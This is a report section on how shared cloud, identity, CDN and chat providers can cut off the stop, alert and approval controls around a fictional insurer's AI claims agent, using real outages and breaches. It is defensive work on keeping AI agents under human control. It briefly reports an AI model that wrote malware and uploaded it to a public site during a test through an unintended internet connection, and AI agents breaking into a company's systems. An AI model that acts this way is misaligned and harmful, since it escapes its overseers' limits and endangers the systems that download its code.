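| Service | What the share is a share of | Largest shares | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Company spending worldwide | AWS 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Third quarter of 2026, Haranas |
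| CDN | All websites | Cloudflare 23.9% | July 2026, W3Techs |
| CDN | Websites with a known reverse proxy | Cloudflare 84.6%, Amazon CloudFront 5.7%, Fastly 3.1% | September 2026, W3Techs |
| CDN | The same, among the top 1,000 websites | Cloudflare 60.5% | July 2026, W3Techs |
| Agents' tool servers | 76 reachable public MCP servers | Cloudflare's network 85.5% | June 2025, Sohail |

The three largest cloud companies together have 61 per cent of cloud spending, and their share has hardly changed in recent years. It was 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent in the same quarter of 2024 and 63 per cent in that of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

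Sohail measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists use in competition cases. The index is the sum of the squared shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and a market with many small firms scores close to 0. The tool servers score 0.736, and Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. However, 56 of the 76 servers came from one hosting platform, Smithery, because Sohail sampled far more servers from its directory than from the other directory. Among the other 20, at least nine were on Cloudflare's network, which is still a large share but a much less extreme one.

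Synergy's cloud figures score only about 0.14 on the same index, which Sohail's scale would class as unconcentrated. Yet a failure in one AWS region disrupted WorkOS, its hosting company and its feature-flag supplier on the same day. Market shares are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular operator's providers overlap. They also vary by country. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) examined popular websites in 150 countries and found that a single hosting provider served 60 per cent of them in Thailand, while none served more than 14 per cent in Iran.

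The evidence on identity services and AI models is less precise. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes single sign-on as typically relying on one large technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, but gives no market shares. Single sign-on creates a shared dependency by design, because one identity provider handles logins for many services.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) notes that a few firms supply the leading AI models and that the infrastructure beneath them is even more concentrated. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified this concentration as a possible risk to the whole financial system. An insurer that switches to another AI lab as a precaution may find that both labs rent computers from the same cloud company.

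### Separate services in the same place

Providers with no supplier in common can still depend on the same building or power line, or be in the same war zone. In March 2026, drones struck several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other data centres.

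Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that a fault in one data centre does not stop the others. This protects customers from a fire or a broken cable, but an attack can hit several sites at once. An operator who had put an agent in the Emirates and its stop console in Bahrain would still have exposed both to the same attacks.

In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main electricity supply to one of the three zones in Google's London region. The power did not come back promptly because of a logic error in an industrial controller, which did not check both the voltage and the position of a circuit breaker. Google's services had problems for about six hours, and Haranas lists Royal Mail, Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds Bank among the businesses affected.

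When a data centre fails, the agents running in it stop too, so the danger is greatest when the agent runs somewhere else. If the insurer's agent had run in Sydney and its only stop console in the London zone, the agent could have kept running for six hours while nobody could use the console.

### Would more providers make things worse?

A large provider may still be more reliable than anything most operators could build. After the October outages, Microsoft began adding a separate process to every Front Door server to load new settings first, so that a faulty change crashes only that process. It also built a separate network, running on day-old settings, for its own critical services. Few insurers could afford to build either. The providers' reports do not compare their services with systems that operators run themselves, so the advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

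Changing or adding providers can also cause failures. On 10 October 2025, ten days before its big outage, WorkOS was moving customers' secrets from an outside encryption supplier to its own product. The move went wrong, and at the peak 28 per cent of AuthKit's authentication requests failed, according to WorkOS's *Elevated API Errors* (2025). Similarly, Microsoft's second portal failure on 9 October came from undoing a workaround for the first.

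Two suppliers can also hold different copies of the same data. In the original version of Workers KV, each part of the system read only from the supplier that had been answering it faster. If the two copies of an entry differed, they could stay different indefinitely. Suppose the insurer had kept a "stop" entry in this store, and the entry had reached only the slower supplier. The console would have shown that the supervisor had stopped the agent, but the agent would have kept reading the other copy and continued working.

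The mechanism that chooses between two paths can also fail. If both of the insurer's stop paths went through one switching service that worked 99.9 per cent of the time, the supervisor would be unable to stop the agent for about nine hours a year, even if both paths always worked. That is much less than the 44 hours with one path, but far more than the 13 minutes expected with two independent paths.

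These are good reasons not to run every part of an agent on two providers, and for most of its work the insurer probably does better with one good provider. They apply less to a second stop path, which can be simple and even rather unreliable. If it works only 95 per cent of the time but shares nothing with the main path, both would be down at once for 0.00499 × 0.05 of the year, or about 2.2 hours. That is half as long as with two excellent paths that share 10 per cent of their failures. The insurer could have a technician shut down the tunnel's connector program on the company's own machine, as long as logging in to that machine does not require the same identity provider.

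## What can an attacker reach through a compromised provider?

A compromise, in which an intruder takes control of part of a provider's service or steals its secrets, can be harder to notice than an outage. During an outage, the supervisor sees an error page. During a compromise, the console may still load, staff may still be able to sign in, and the log may show only requests with valid credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some attempts to misuse AI models involve credentials stolen from business customers, and that these attempts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

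Safeguards against outages may not protect against a compromised provider. An approval step that fails closed holds back payments when no answer arrives, but an intruder who controls the chat service can send an approval. Adding providers can also increase the risk. If each provider independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise is 4.9 per cent with five providers (1 − 0.99⁵) and 9.6 per cent with ten. A second provider lets the insurer keep working when the first one fails, but if both can grant access to the same systems, an intruder needs to break into only one.

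An agent's normal activity can also hide an intruder. An AI agent that handles claims may read hundreds of records a day, at any hour, so a thief using its credentials would probably stand out less than one using a human claims handler's.

### A stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own authentication tokens, which let it break into mailboxes at 22 organisations. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board links the group to China in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group's more than 500 victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

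Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's business email service accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so the group could access essentially any account on that service. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

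The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June through a rule its staff had written to search a log of mailbox access for unusual patterns. The log came only with a more expensive licence. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. It discovered only on 26 June that the tokens had not come from its own identity system. It then identified the other 21 organisations.

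None of the victims could have ended the access alone, because only Microsoft could make its services reject the key.

In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID that would have given an attacker similar power without a stolen key. Microsoft's internal services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act on behalf of users, and an old management interface let one customer's tokens work on another customer's accounts. *One Token to rule them all* explains that an attacker could have done anything a customer's most senior administrators can do, such as taking over accounts, creating new ones and granting them any permission. From there the attacker could have reached Microsoft 365 and Azure. An operator running an agent on Azure could have lost control of the agent's account, its server and the supervisor's sign-in at once.

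Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it by 17 July, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* reports that virtually all customers were exposed, but finds no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than usual because, according to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have used the flaw without leaving a trace. Microsoft published its notice in September and told customers they did not need to act, so an operator who read only the notice would have had little reason to look for unfamiliar accounts.

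### Support files at an identity provider

Okta is an identity provider with more than 18,000 customers. In autumn 2023, an intruder used a stolen credential to enter Okta's support case system. Bradbury (2023) reports in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that this system is separate from the sign-in service, which was working normally.

Customers had uploaded recordings of browser traffic to the support system to help engineers reproduce faults, and some of these recordings contained session tokens. A session token shows that a user has already signed in, so a thief with one needs no password. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that intruders could use the stolen tokens to add authorised users to a customer's account or change existing ones. An intruder with an administrator's token could therefore have created an account posing as a supervisor.

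Okta's security chief later reported that the intruder had access to files from 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*). In late November, Okta added that the intruder had taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users.

Outside companies alerted Okta to the breach. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, according to Bradbury's published timeline. The security company BeyondTrust notified Okta on 2 October, according to a complaint from Cloudflare, an Okta customer, quoted on the personal blog Barnes Tech. The intruder kept access for another 15 days. Okta revoked the session tokens in the files and advised customers to remove credentials and tokens from recordings before sharing them, according to Tech Newsday's *Okta customers'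 data exposed in support system breach* (2023). The intruder also tried to get into Cloudflare, but Cloudflare's own security practices prevented it, according to Barnes Tech.

An insurer whose agent cannot sign in might well send its identity provider a recording of this kind. Doing so would hand over the token, and the insurer would see nothing unusual in its own records until somebody used the token.

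### Tokens held by a chat product

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let Drift use customers' accounts at other services, mainly the sales database Salesforce. Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott.

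From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that the theft affected up to 700 Salesloft customers. Google investigated and found that the theft did not involve any flaw in Salesforce's platform. Paganini's *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (2025) reports that the thieves also wanted credentials for other services, such as AWS access keys and tokens for the data company Snowflake. One token from a chatbot could therefore give an intruder access to a sales database and then to a cloud account.

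Customers learned of the danger in stages:

- On 20 August, Salesloft revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce, according to the security company Field Effect. Its notice that day asked customers to reconnect but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out.
- On 26 August, Google warned publicly of the data theft.
- On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves also had tokens for Drift Email. They had used these on 9 August to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, according to the cloud security company Wiz.

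A customer who relied on the first notice would have renewed the Salesforce connection and left the email connection unchanged for another eight days. Google then revoked the affected tokens and switched off Drift's connection to Workspace. Wiz advises customers to replace every token and key for every application connected to Drift.

The thieves could use the chatbot's permissions directly, so they did not need to trick it or take control of it. Switching it off would not have stopped them. Likewise, if someone copied an agent's stored tokens, a supervisor who saw suspicious requests in the agent's name could shut the agent down, but the requests could continue.

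### Software altered before it reaches the operator

The API router LiteLLM is also a software package that developers can build into their own programs. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two altered versions of it on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software. The altered code stole cloud credentials and the keys and passwords for servers, according to the security company Trend Micro.

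The company FutureSearch was the first to report the altered code to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Trend Micro attributes the discovery to luck. A bug in the malicious code made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the machines it ran on. Without that bug, the theft might have continued unnoticed.

The altered versions went online at 10:39 UTC, but accounts differ on how long they stayed available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, whereas NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to British health organisations, gives an end time of 13:38, almost three hours after they appeared. An operator whose systems installed LiteLLM at noon would be safe only if the first account is right. It would do better to assume it was exposed and replace its keys, because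 blocking the download does not protect keys that the code has already sent to the attacker.

LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran while preparing new releases. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made server image were unaffected because that image specifies the exact version of every component and did not fetch the new release.

The effects reached companies that might never have chosen LiteLLM. Tom's Hardware traces a breach at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI labs, to the LiteLLM compromise. Information from Mercor then helped unauthorised people use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access.

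An AI model has also published malware by itself. GovTech describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote malware and uploaded it to a public download site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems downloaded it, including one at a cybersecurity company. Anthropic had told the models in its tests that they had no internet access, but a mistake in another company's test environment had left a connection open.

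### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. The agents got in through other companies' business software. According to Anthropic, the researchers had first spent several days trying to breach Anthropic's own software without success (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

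Cathedral and Anthropic agree that Cathedral reached internal business systems. Cathedral says this included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirms access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contact details and some basic user account records. It denies that the researchers reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

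Anthropic told the Washington Post that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic's statement that the monitoring flagged "some of the activity" implies that it missed the rest. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a repair, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Post's story.

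Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was and how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's reply that it kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good practice in security research. Each company has a commercial interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic sells the service in question. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. He judged that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

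When Cathedral made its disclosure, nobody had named the suppliers or the flaws, so other companies with the same software could not tell whether they were exposed.

### Who noticed, and what ended the access

| Case | Organisations affected | How long | Who noticed first | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft key, 2023 | 22 | At least six weeks | A customer, the State Department | Microsoft had to make its services reject the key (inferred) |
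| Okta support files, 2023 | 134, plus contact details from nearly all support users | 19 days | 1Password, an outside company | Okta revoked the tokens in the files |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | No known victims, virtually all customers exposed | 3 days from report to repair | An outside researcher | Microsoft repaired the flaw |
| Drift tokens, 2025 | Up to 700 | At least 10 days of data theft | Salesloft | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google revoked tokens |
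| LiteLLM package, 2026 | Mercor and an unknown number of others | 40 minutes or 3 hours | FutureSearch, an outside company | PyPI blocked the versions, and users had to replace their keys |
| Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Anthropic | Under 12 hours to find a way in | Anthropic, for part of the activity | Anthropic cut off access the same day |

In four of the six cases, someone outside the provider noticed the breach first. An operator therefore cannot count on its provider to warn it, and its own records of what an agent's account has done may be the first evidence of a theft elsewhere. The forged tokens would have passed any signature check, but the State Department found them by checking logs of how people were using its mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies provide such logs to all customers at no extra charge.

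### Who could direct the insurer's agent?

None of these accounts describes an intruder taking over an agent like the insurer's, so the table's entries are inferences about what similar compromises would allow in the insurer's deployment. The table also includes the tunnel provider and the CDN, although none of the six incidents took place at either.

| What the intruder controls | Could they direct the agent? | Could they disable its supervision? | What would limit the damage |
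|---|---|---|---|
| The identity provider's signing key | Yes, if the insurer's staff use it to sign in to the AI lab's console | Yes, by posing as a supervisor | Limits that the payment system enforces itself |
| An administrator's session from a support file | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, by removing supervisors' access | Removing tokens from files, and ending sessions quickly |
| Copies of the agent's stored tokens | No, but they could act in its name | No, but stopping the agent would not stop them | Narrow permissions, and tools that outsiders cannot reach |
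| The orchestration program, through an altered package | Yes | Partly, since the program could ignore "stop" entries and skip approvals | A payment system that checks approvals itself |
| The tunnel provider | No, but they could cut off its tools | No | Inner encryption |
| The CDN in front of the console | Only through commands in the console | Yes, by dropping a "stop" command and showing a false page | A way to stop the agent that avoids the CDN |
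| The AI lab's sales and personnel systems | No, if they are separate from the model service | No | That separation |
| The AI lab's model service | Yes | Not directly | Limits that the payment system enforces itself |

Losing a signing key would do the most damage because it affects both what the agent is allowed to do and how it is supervised. Anthropic's tunnel accepts connections only from Claude, so an intruder could not send a forged token to the insurer's policy server over the internet. But if the insurer's administrators sign in to Anthropic through the same identity provider, the intruder could pose as one of them and have Claude send requests through the tunnel. The supervisor might then see a second agent that nobody in the company had started.

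The tunnel's inner encryption would not have helped in any of the six cases, because none of the intruders relied on intercepting traffic. The closed firewall would have been more useful. The thieves in the Drift case could use the tokens they stole because Salesforce accepts requests over the internet. A stolen token for the insurer's policy server would be useless to someone who could not reach that server.

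Permissions enforced by the tools protect against more kinds of compromise. Suppose the payment system itself limits the agent's payments to AUD 1,000 a day. An intruder who directed the agent for 19 days, the length of the Okta intruder's access, could take at most AUD 19,000. Over six weeks, the length of the Microsoft intrusion, the maximum would be AUD 42,000. The insurer could reduce the possible loss further by paying only into bank accounts that customers registered before they made a claim.

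These limits hold only if the intruder cannot change them. If staff who manage the payment system sign in through the compromised identity provider, the intruder could pose as an administrator and raise the daily limit or register a new bank account. Payment limits also do not protect customers' records. To keep an intruder from copying the whole database, the policy server could release only the record for the claim in progress.

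Approvals need the same independence, because an altered orchestration program could pay without asking a claims handler. The payment system could prevent this by refusing any order that lacks proof that a handler approved this amount for this customer. The proof would have to come from outside the orchestration program, and if it came through the chat service, an intruder there could forge it. Cathedral's researchers could read Slack messages at Anthropic. Read access alone would not let an intruder approve a payment, but many chat integrations can also post messages.

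The supervisor's best response depends on what the intruder has taken. If the orchestration program is malicious, shutting down its server stops the program, but the insurer must also replace every key the program could read. If the intruder has copied the agent's tokens, she has to revoke them, because shutting down the server doesn't stop the intruder from using them. If the intruder has forged an identity, both steps may fail, because the intruder can issue new tokens and sign in again. She may not know which of these has happened. Microsoft didn't know for ten days in June 2023. If she doesn't know, the technician should first shut down the tunnel's connector program, which stops all requests through the tunnel no matter who sent them, and then archive the tunnel.

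## Can people still supervise an agent when the monitoring runs on the same providers?

The supervisor can shut down a server or a tunnel only after she learns that something is wrong. To learn this, she needs activity records that arrive, alerts that reach someone and a console that opens. To review individual payments, claims handlers also need an approval channel that confirms the approver's identity. An insurer that uses Microsoft's office software may get several of these from Microsoft.

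Suppose the fictional insurer does so. Its agent still runs on an AWS server and uses an Anthropic model. But staff now sign in through Entra ID, approve payments in Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service), and receive email alerts through Exchange Online. The insurer also uses Defender, a family of Microsoft security products, to detect suspicious sign-ins.

| What supervision needs | How the insurer provides it | Outside companies involved |
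|---|---|---|
| Activity records | The orchestration program saves a record of each step in cloud storage. The payment system keeps its own log inside the insurer's network. | AWS for the first, none for the second |
| Alerts | A monitoring program emails the supervisor about duplicate payments. Defender reports suspicious sign-ins. | AWS and Microsoft |
| Console | Staff open a web page and sign in. | The CDN, AWS and Microsoft |
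| Approvals | A handler answers a message in Teams, and Entra ID confirms who the handler is. | Microsoft |

The items in three of the four rows depend on Microsoft, while the agent itself needs Microsoft only for its access tokens. A Microsoft outage could therefore leave the agent working and its supervisors without information.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online lost access to their mailboxes. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a defect in Windows that had existed for some time without causing trouble. The defect affected the network gateway, a group of servers that connections to Exchange Online and many other services pass through.

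The defect came with an update in July. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the update passed its load tests because Microsoft had run them mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. On newer machines with more cores, tasks inside Windows competed for the same lock, which lets only one task proceed at a time. Under heavy load, this used up the server's processing capacity and memory.

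Three conditions then came together:

- Part of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Microsoft's final report gives planned maintenance as the reason, whereas its preliminary account had blamed an unrelated fault the day before for the loss of nearly 14 per cent.
- Teams traffic had moved to the same gateway about 15 hours earlier. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes this as a routine, automatic step.
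- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

According to Microsoft, the gateway would normally have handled all three at once. Because of the defect, servers began to freeze. The system redirected their traffic to healthy servers, as it would after any ordinary fault, and those froze too. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding, and the barriers between regions did not contain the failure.

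Waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as engineers restarted it. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the change was months old, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC the next day.

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC on 13 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. It could be shorter for individual customers, and Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, puts the loss for his own organisation at nearly 18 hours. In Sydney, the outage officially ran from 3:20 a.m. on Friday to 3:10 a.m. on Saturday. Engineers repaired the Asia-Pacific servers first but did not start until 6:20 p.m. Sydney time, so an insurer there could have been without email for the whole working day.

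### What supervisors could still see

Microsoft's list of affected services includes Teams, Defender, Copilot (its AI assistant), Purview (which helps companies control and audit their data) and Intune (which manages staff devices). Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that most services other than Exchange Online largely stayed available but lost the functions that rely on Exchange Online. Office Watch reports that Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that many customers could not reach Copilot and Defender at all, which may reflect the variation between regions and times that Microsoft acknowledges.

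Entra ID is not on Microsoft's list, which suggests that the insurer's staff could have signed in to their console, unlike many customers of AWS and Cloudflare in the outages of 2025. Some sign-ins may still have failed. Approval requests in Teams would probably have arrived too, but the supervisor's email alerts would have come late or not at all.

The evidence about security alerts is weaker. *Microsoft 365 Outage Set to Ramp up Security Risks to Organizations* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that Marie Wilcox, an executive at the digital forensics company Binalyze, expected that many security teams would have lost access to Defender or to alerts sent through Outlook. She said this during the outage and gave no figures, and her company sells tools for investigating incidents.

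Microsoft's final report gives more detail about email security. A feature that removes malicious messages after delivery ran late because it lacked current threat information, according to a summary by the news site Neowin quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Jornal 24 Horas' *Apagão da Microsoft* (2026) reports that staff also had difficulty managing quarantined email. Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began.

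### Three outages with different gaps

On 2 December 2025, a surge in traffic overloaded the machines behind the Defender portal, the website where security staff read and investigate alerts. *Widespread Microsoft Defender Outage Leaves Security Teams Flying Blind* (Doyle, 2025) reports that many customers could not see their alerts, device lists or threat-hunting dashboards. The outage reportedly lasted more than ten hours (AHA, *H-ISAC TLP White Informational*). Some threat-hunting alerts were also missing (SC Media, *Microsoft Defender XDR portal hit by extended outage*), so customers who got into the portal could not assume that its list of alerts was complete.

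In January 2026, email and the Defender and Purview portals failed together, according to Microsoft's service notice *MO1221364*. The security company Cyderes could still see new alerts because connectors passed them directly into its own system. IsDown's *Microsoft 365 Outage and Degradation* (2026) records that Defender's protection on customers' devices also kept running.

The failure on 31 August 2026 lasted longest. According to Messageware, a company that sells security software for email servers, it began in Exchange Online and spread to Teams, Defender, the administrators' portal and Microsoft Graph. Most services had recovered after about two days, but a few, including Exchange Online, took longer. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "core authentication configuration" problem without explaining further. Some outlets suspected an expired certificate, but Microsoft did not confirm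 this.

Messageware blames an identity system that all the services share. Microsoft said in its updates that the fault was in internal services of Exchange Online, so programs may have been unable to authenticate to one another while people could still sign in. Whichever account is right, this outage would have been worse for the insurer than November's, because it could have disrupted approvals in Teams as well as email alerts.

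| Outage | Length | What people lost | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Over 10 hours | The Defender portal | Not reported |
| 22 January 2026 | About 15 hours, as Cyderes recorded it | Email, and the Defender and Purview portals | Alerts through connectors, and protection on devices |
| 31 August 2026 | About two days for most services | Email, Teams, Defender and the administrators' portal | Not reported |
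| 12–13 November 2026 | 23 h 50 min | Email, and functions of other services that rely on it | Teams chats and meetings, for most people |

These accounts show that an operator who relied on Microsoft for alerts could have lost some alerts four times in less than a year. None of the accounts describes an AI agent that kept working unsupervised.

In another case, early in 2026, one change to a storage account's settings took down virtual servers, managed identities and the Defender portal, according to Adversary Lab's *Microsoft is auto closing your alerts*. An agent hosted at Microsoft might have stopped along with its monitoring. The insurer's agent runs at AWS, so this outage would not have stopped it.

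### When nobody answers a request for approval

The operator has to decide in advance what the agent does if no approval arrives. Suppose the Sydney insurer asked for approvals by email, and the agent proposed 40 payments of AUD 250 on the Friday of the November outage.

| If no answer arrives, the program | Paid without review | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Nothing | All 40 wait until Monday |
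| Pays after one hour | AUD 10,000 | All customers get their money on Friday |
| Cancels the proposal after one hour | Nothing | Staff or customers must start all 40 again |
| Pays up to AUD 1,000 in total, then waits | AUD 1,000 | Four are paid and 36 wait |

Waiting protects the insurer's money but doubles the handlers' usual work on Monday. At three minutes per claim, 80 claims take four hours instead of the usual two for half as many. Tired or hurried handlers may approve a duplicate they would otherwise catch.

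If the program pays when nobody answers, anyone who can block the channel to the handler can get payments approved without forging a reply. A limit on total payments keeps this loss small, provided the payment system enforces it.

Microsoft's customers faced a similar choice in November with Safe Links, which checks web addresses in messages before a user opens them. Slashdot reported that when the check had problems, some users may have seen a "Skip verification" option, depending on their organisation's policy. That option leaves the decision to someone who wants to get on with work and can't check the address themselves.

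A late reply can also cause a duplicate payment. A handler might approve a claim by email on Friday, hear nothing, and pay the customer by hand. If the email arrives on Saturday, the agent could pay again. Each request needs its own number and an expiry time. The payment system should accept an approval only once, before the request expires, and only if nobody has paid the claim.

Staff may also improvise when the usual channel fails. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told Maundrill that an outage gives criminals a perfect excuse to call employees and pose as IT support. A caller could also pose as a claims handler with payments to approve. The insurer could prepare a simple approval page inside its own network, with accounts that do not depend on Entra ID, and tell staff to accept approvals only from that page.

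The handler also needs to see what she is approving. If the message arrives but the console does not open, she may know only the amount and the customer's name. The payment system would still accept her approval, even though she had reviewed very little.

### Keeping records until they can arrive

A program that cannot deliver its records can store them and send them later, which engineers call buffering and replay. Email works this way, and the November outage tested the method at a very large scale. Jornal 24 Horas reports that Microsoft extended the period for retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours. The outage ended ten minutes short of 24 hours, but 365Fanatic reports that Microsoft needed more time to clear the backlog and declared the incident resolved almost 36 hours after it began. Without the extension, some messages from the first hours would probably have expired before delivery.

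All the queued business email eventually arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices. A buffer therefore needs to hold records for longer than any outage the operator expects, plus the time needed to clear the backlog.

An agent like the insurer's rarely runs short of storage space. At 40 claims a day, 20 steps per claim and 5 kilobytes per step, its records fill about 4 megabytes a day. The location of the buffer matters more, because if the only copy is on the agent's server, a supervisor who terminates the server to stop the agent may delete the evidence of what it did. An altered orchestration program could also rewrite records before sending them.

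The payment system's log avoids both problems because it is inside the insurer's network and the agent cannot change it. The log records every payment order, but not why the model proposed it. The insurer can also have the payment system refuse any order it cannot log, though a full disk would then stop payments.

Wilcox recommends treating the hours of an outage as a security incident, even if no attacker caused it. Security teams should review sign-ins, mailbox rules and account changes, and take evidence directly from devices instead of relying on the platform that failed. For the insurer, this would mean comparing the payment system's log with the orchestration program's records once those records arrive.

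Replayed records may not trigger the alerts they would have triggered if they had arrived on time. A rule that looks for two identical payments in the past hour may ignore records that arrive a day late. The operator has to rerun its rules over the whole period the records cover, using the time of each action rather than the time its record arrived.

### Noticing that nothing is arriving

When people rely on alerts to supervise an agent, a lack of alerts can mean that the agent is behaving well or that the alerts have stopped. From 17 February to 17 November 2025, some records of sign-ins through Entra ID did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that customers use to detect suspicious activity. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) attributes the gap to an error in Microsoft's code. The records remained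 in Entra's own portal, but Defender for Cloud Apps could not raise alerts about sign-ins whose records it had not received. Microsoft installed a fix on 30 November and told customers about the gap in March 2026.

A common safeguard is a heartbeat, a message that a system sends at fixed intervals to show that it is working. The insurer's monitoring program could email one every five minutes to a receiver at another company, which would phone the supervisor after three missed messages. In the November outage, her phone might have rung at about 3:35 a.m. Sydney time, about five minutes before Microsoft's first notice. The call would also need to work without Microsoft, or the alarm could fail along with the email.

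A heartbeat would not have revealed the missing sign-in records, because most of the system was still working. The insurer can detect a partial loss by comparing two counts of the same events. If the payment system logged 40 payments one day and the monitoring program received records of 38, someone should look for the other two.

The insurer can also test the whole chain by setting off a harmless alert, for example with a duplicate payment on a test account, and checking that a person responds. This would reveal a disabled rule or an unread mailbox. Providers can also change alert rules themselves. Adversary Lab reports that in February 2026 Microsoft began to close some email security alerts automatically for customers who had not opted out. An operator who had not read the announcement would have seen fewer alerts and might have concluded there was less to worry about.

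If an alarm goes off whenever a heartbeat is missed, any brief network fault can produce a call at night. Staff will start to ignore the calls if most of them are false alarms. Requiring several missed heartbeats before the alarm goes off makes false alarms less common but delays the real ones.

### Evidence that comes late and control that is gone

Buffering preserves evidence for later review, but that review cannot prevent a payment the agent has already made. A broken control can also leave staff unable to act even when they know what is wrong. *Microsoft 365 degraded*, a Microsoft notice copied by the university WPI, warns that some remedies approved by security staff might fail and that pages listing incidents and alerts might not open.

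Evidence that arrives late is enough to supervise some of an agent's actions but not others. If the claims agent pays a customer twice, the insurer can find the duplicate the next day and ask for the money back, though it may not recover all of it. If the agent emails one customer's medical details to another, the insurer can find out what happened but cannot undo the disclosure.

A late alert can also leave a working stop button unused while the agent keeps making mistakes. Suppose the agent pays small claims without approval and, at 9 a.m., starts making five duplicate payments an hour, each of AUD 250. If an alert reaches the supervisor at 9:15, she can stop the agent after one or two duplicates. If the alert sits in a mail queue until 5 p.m., the agent will have made 40, worth AUD 10,000.

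The insurer can therefore decide which actions the agent may take while its alerts or approvals are down. It could let the agent keep looking up policies and drafting proposals, since staff can check that work later, but hold every payment and customer message until a handler has a chance to review and reject it.

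## Will a stop command work, and should an agent stop when it loses contact?

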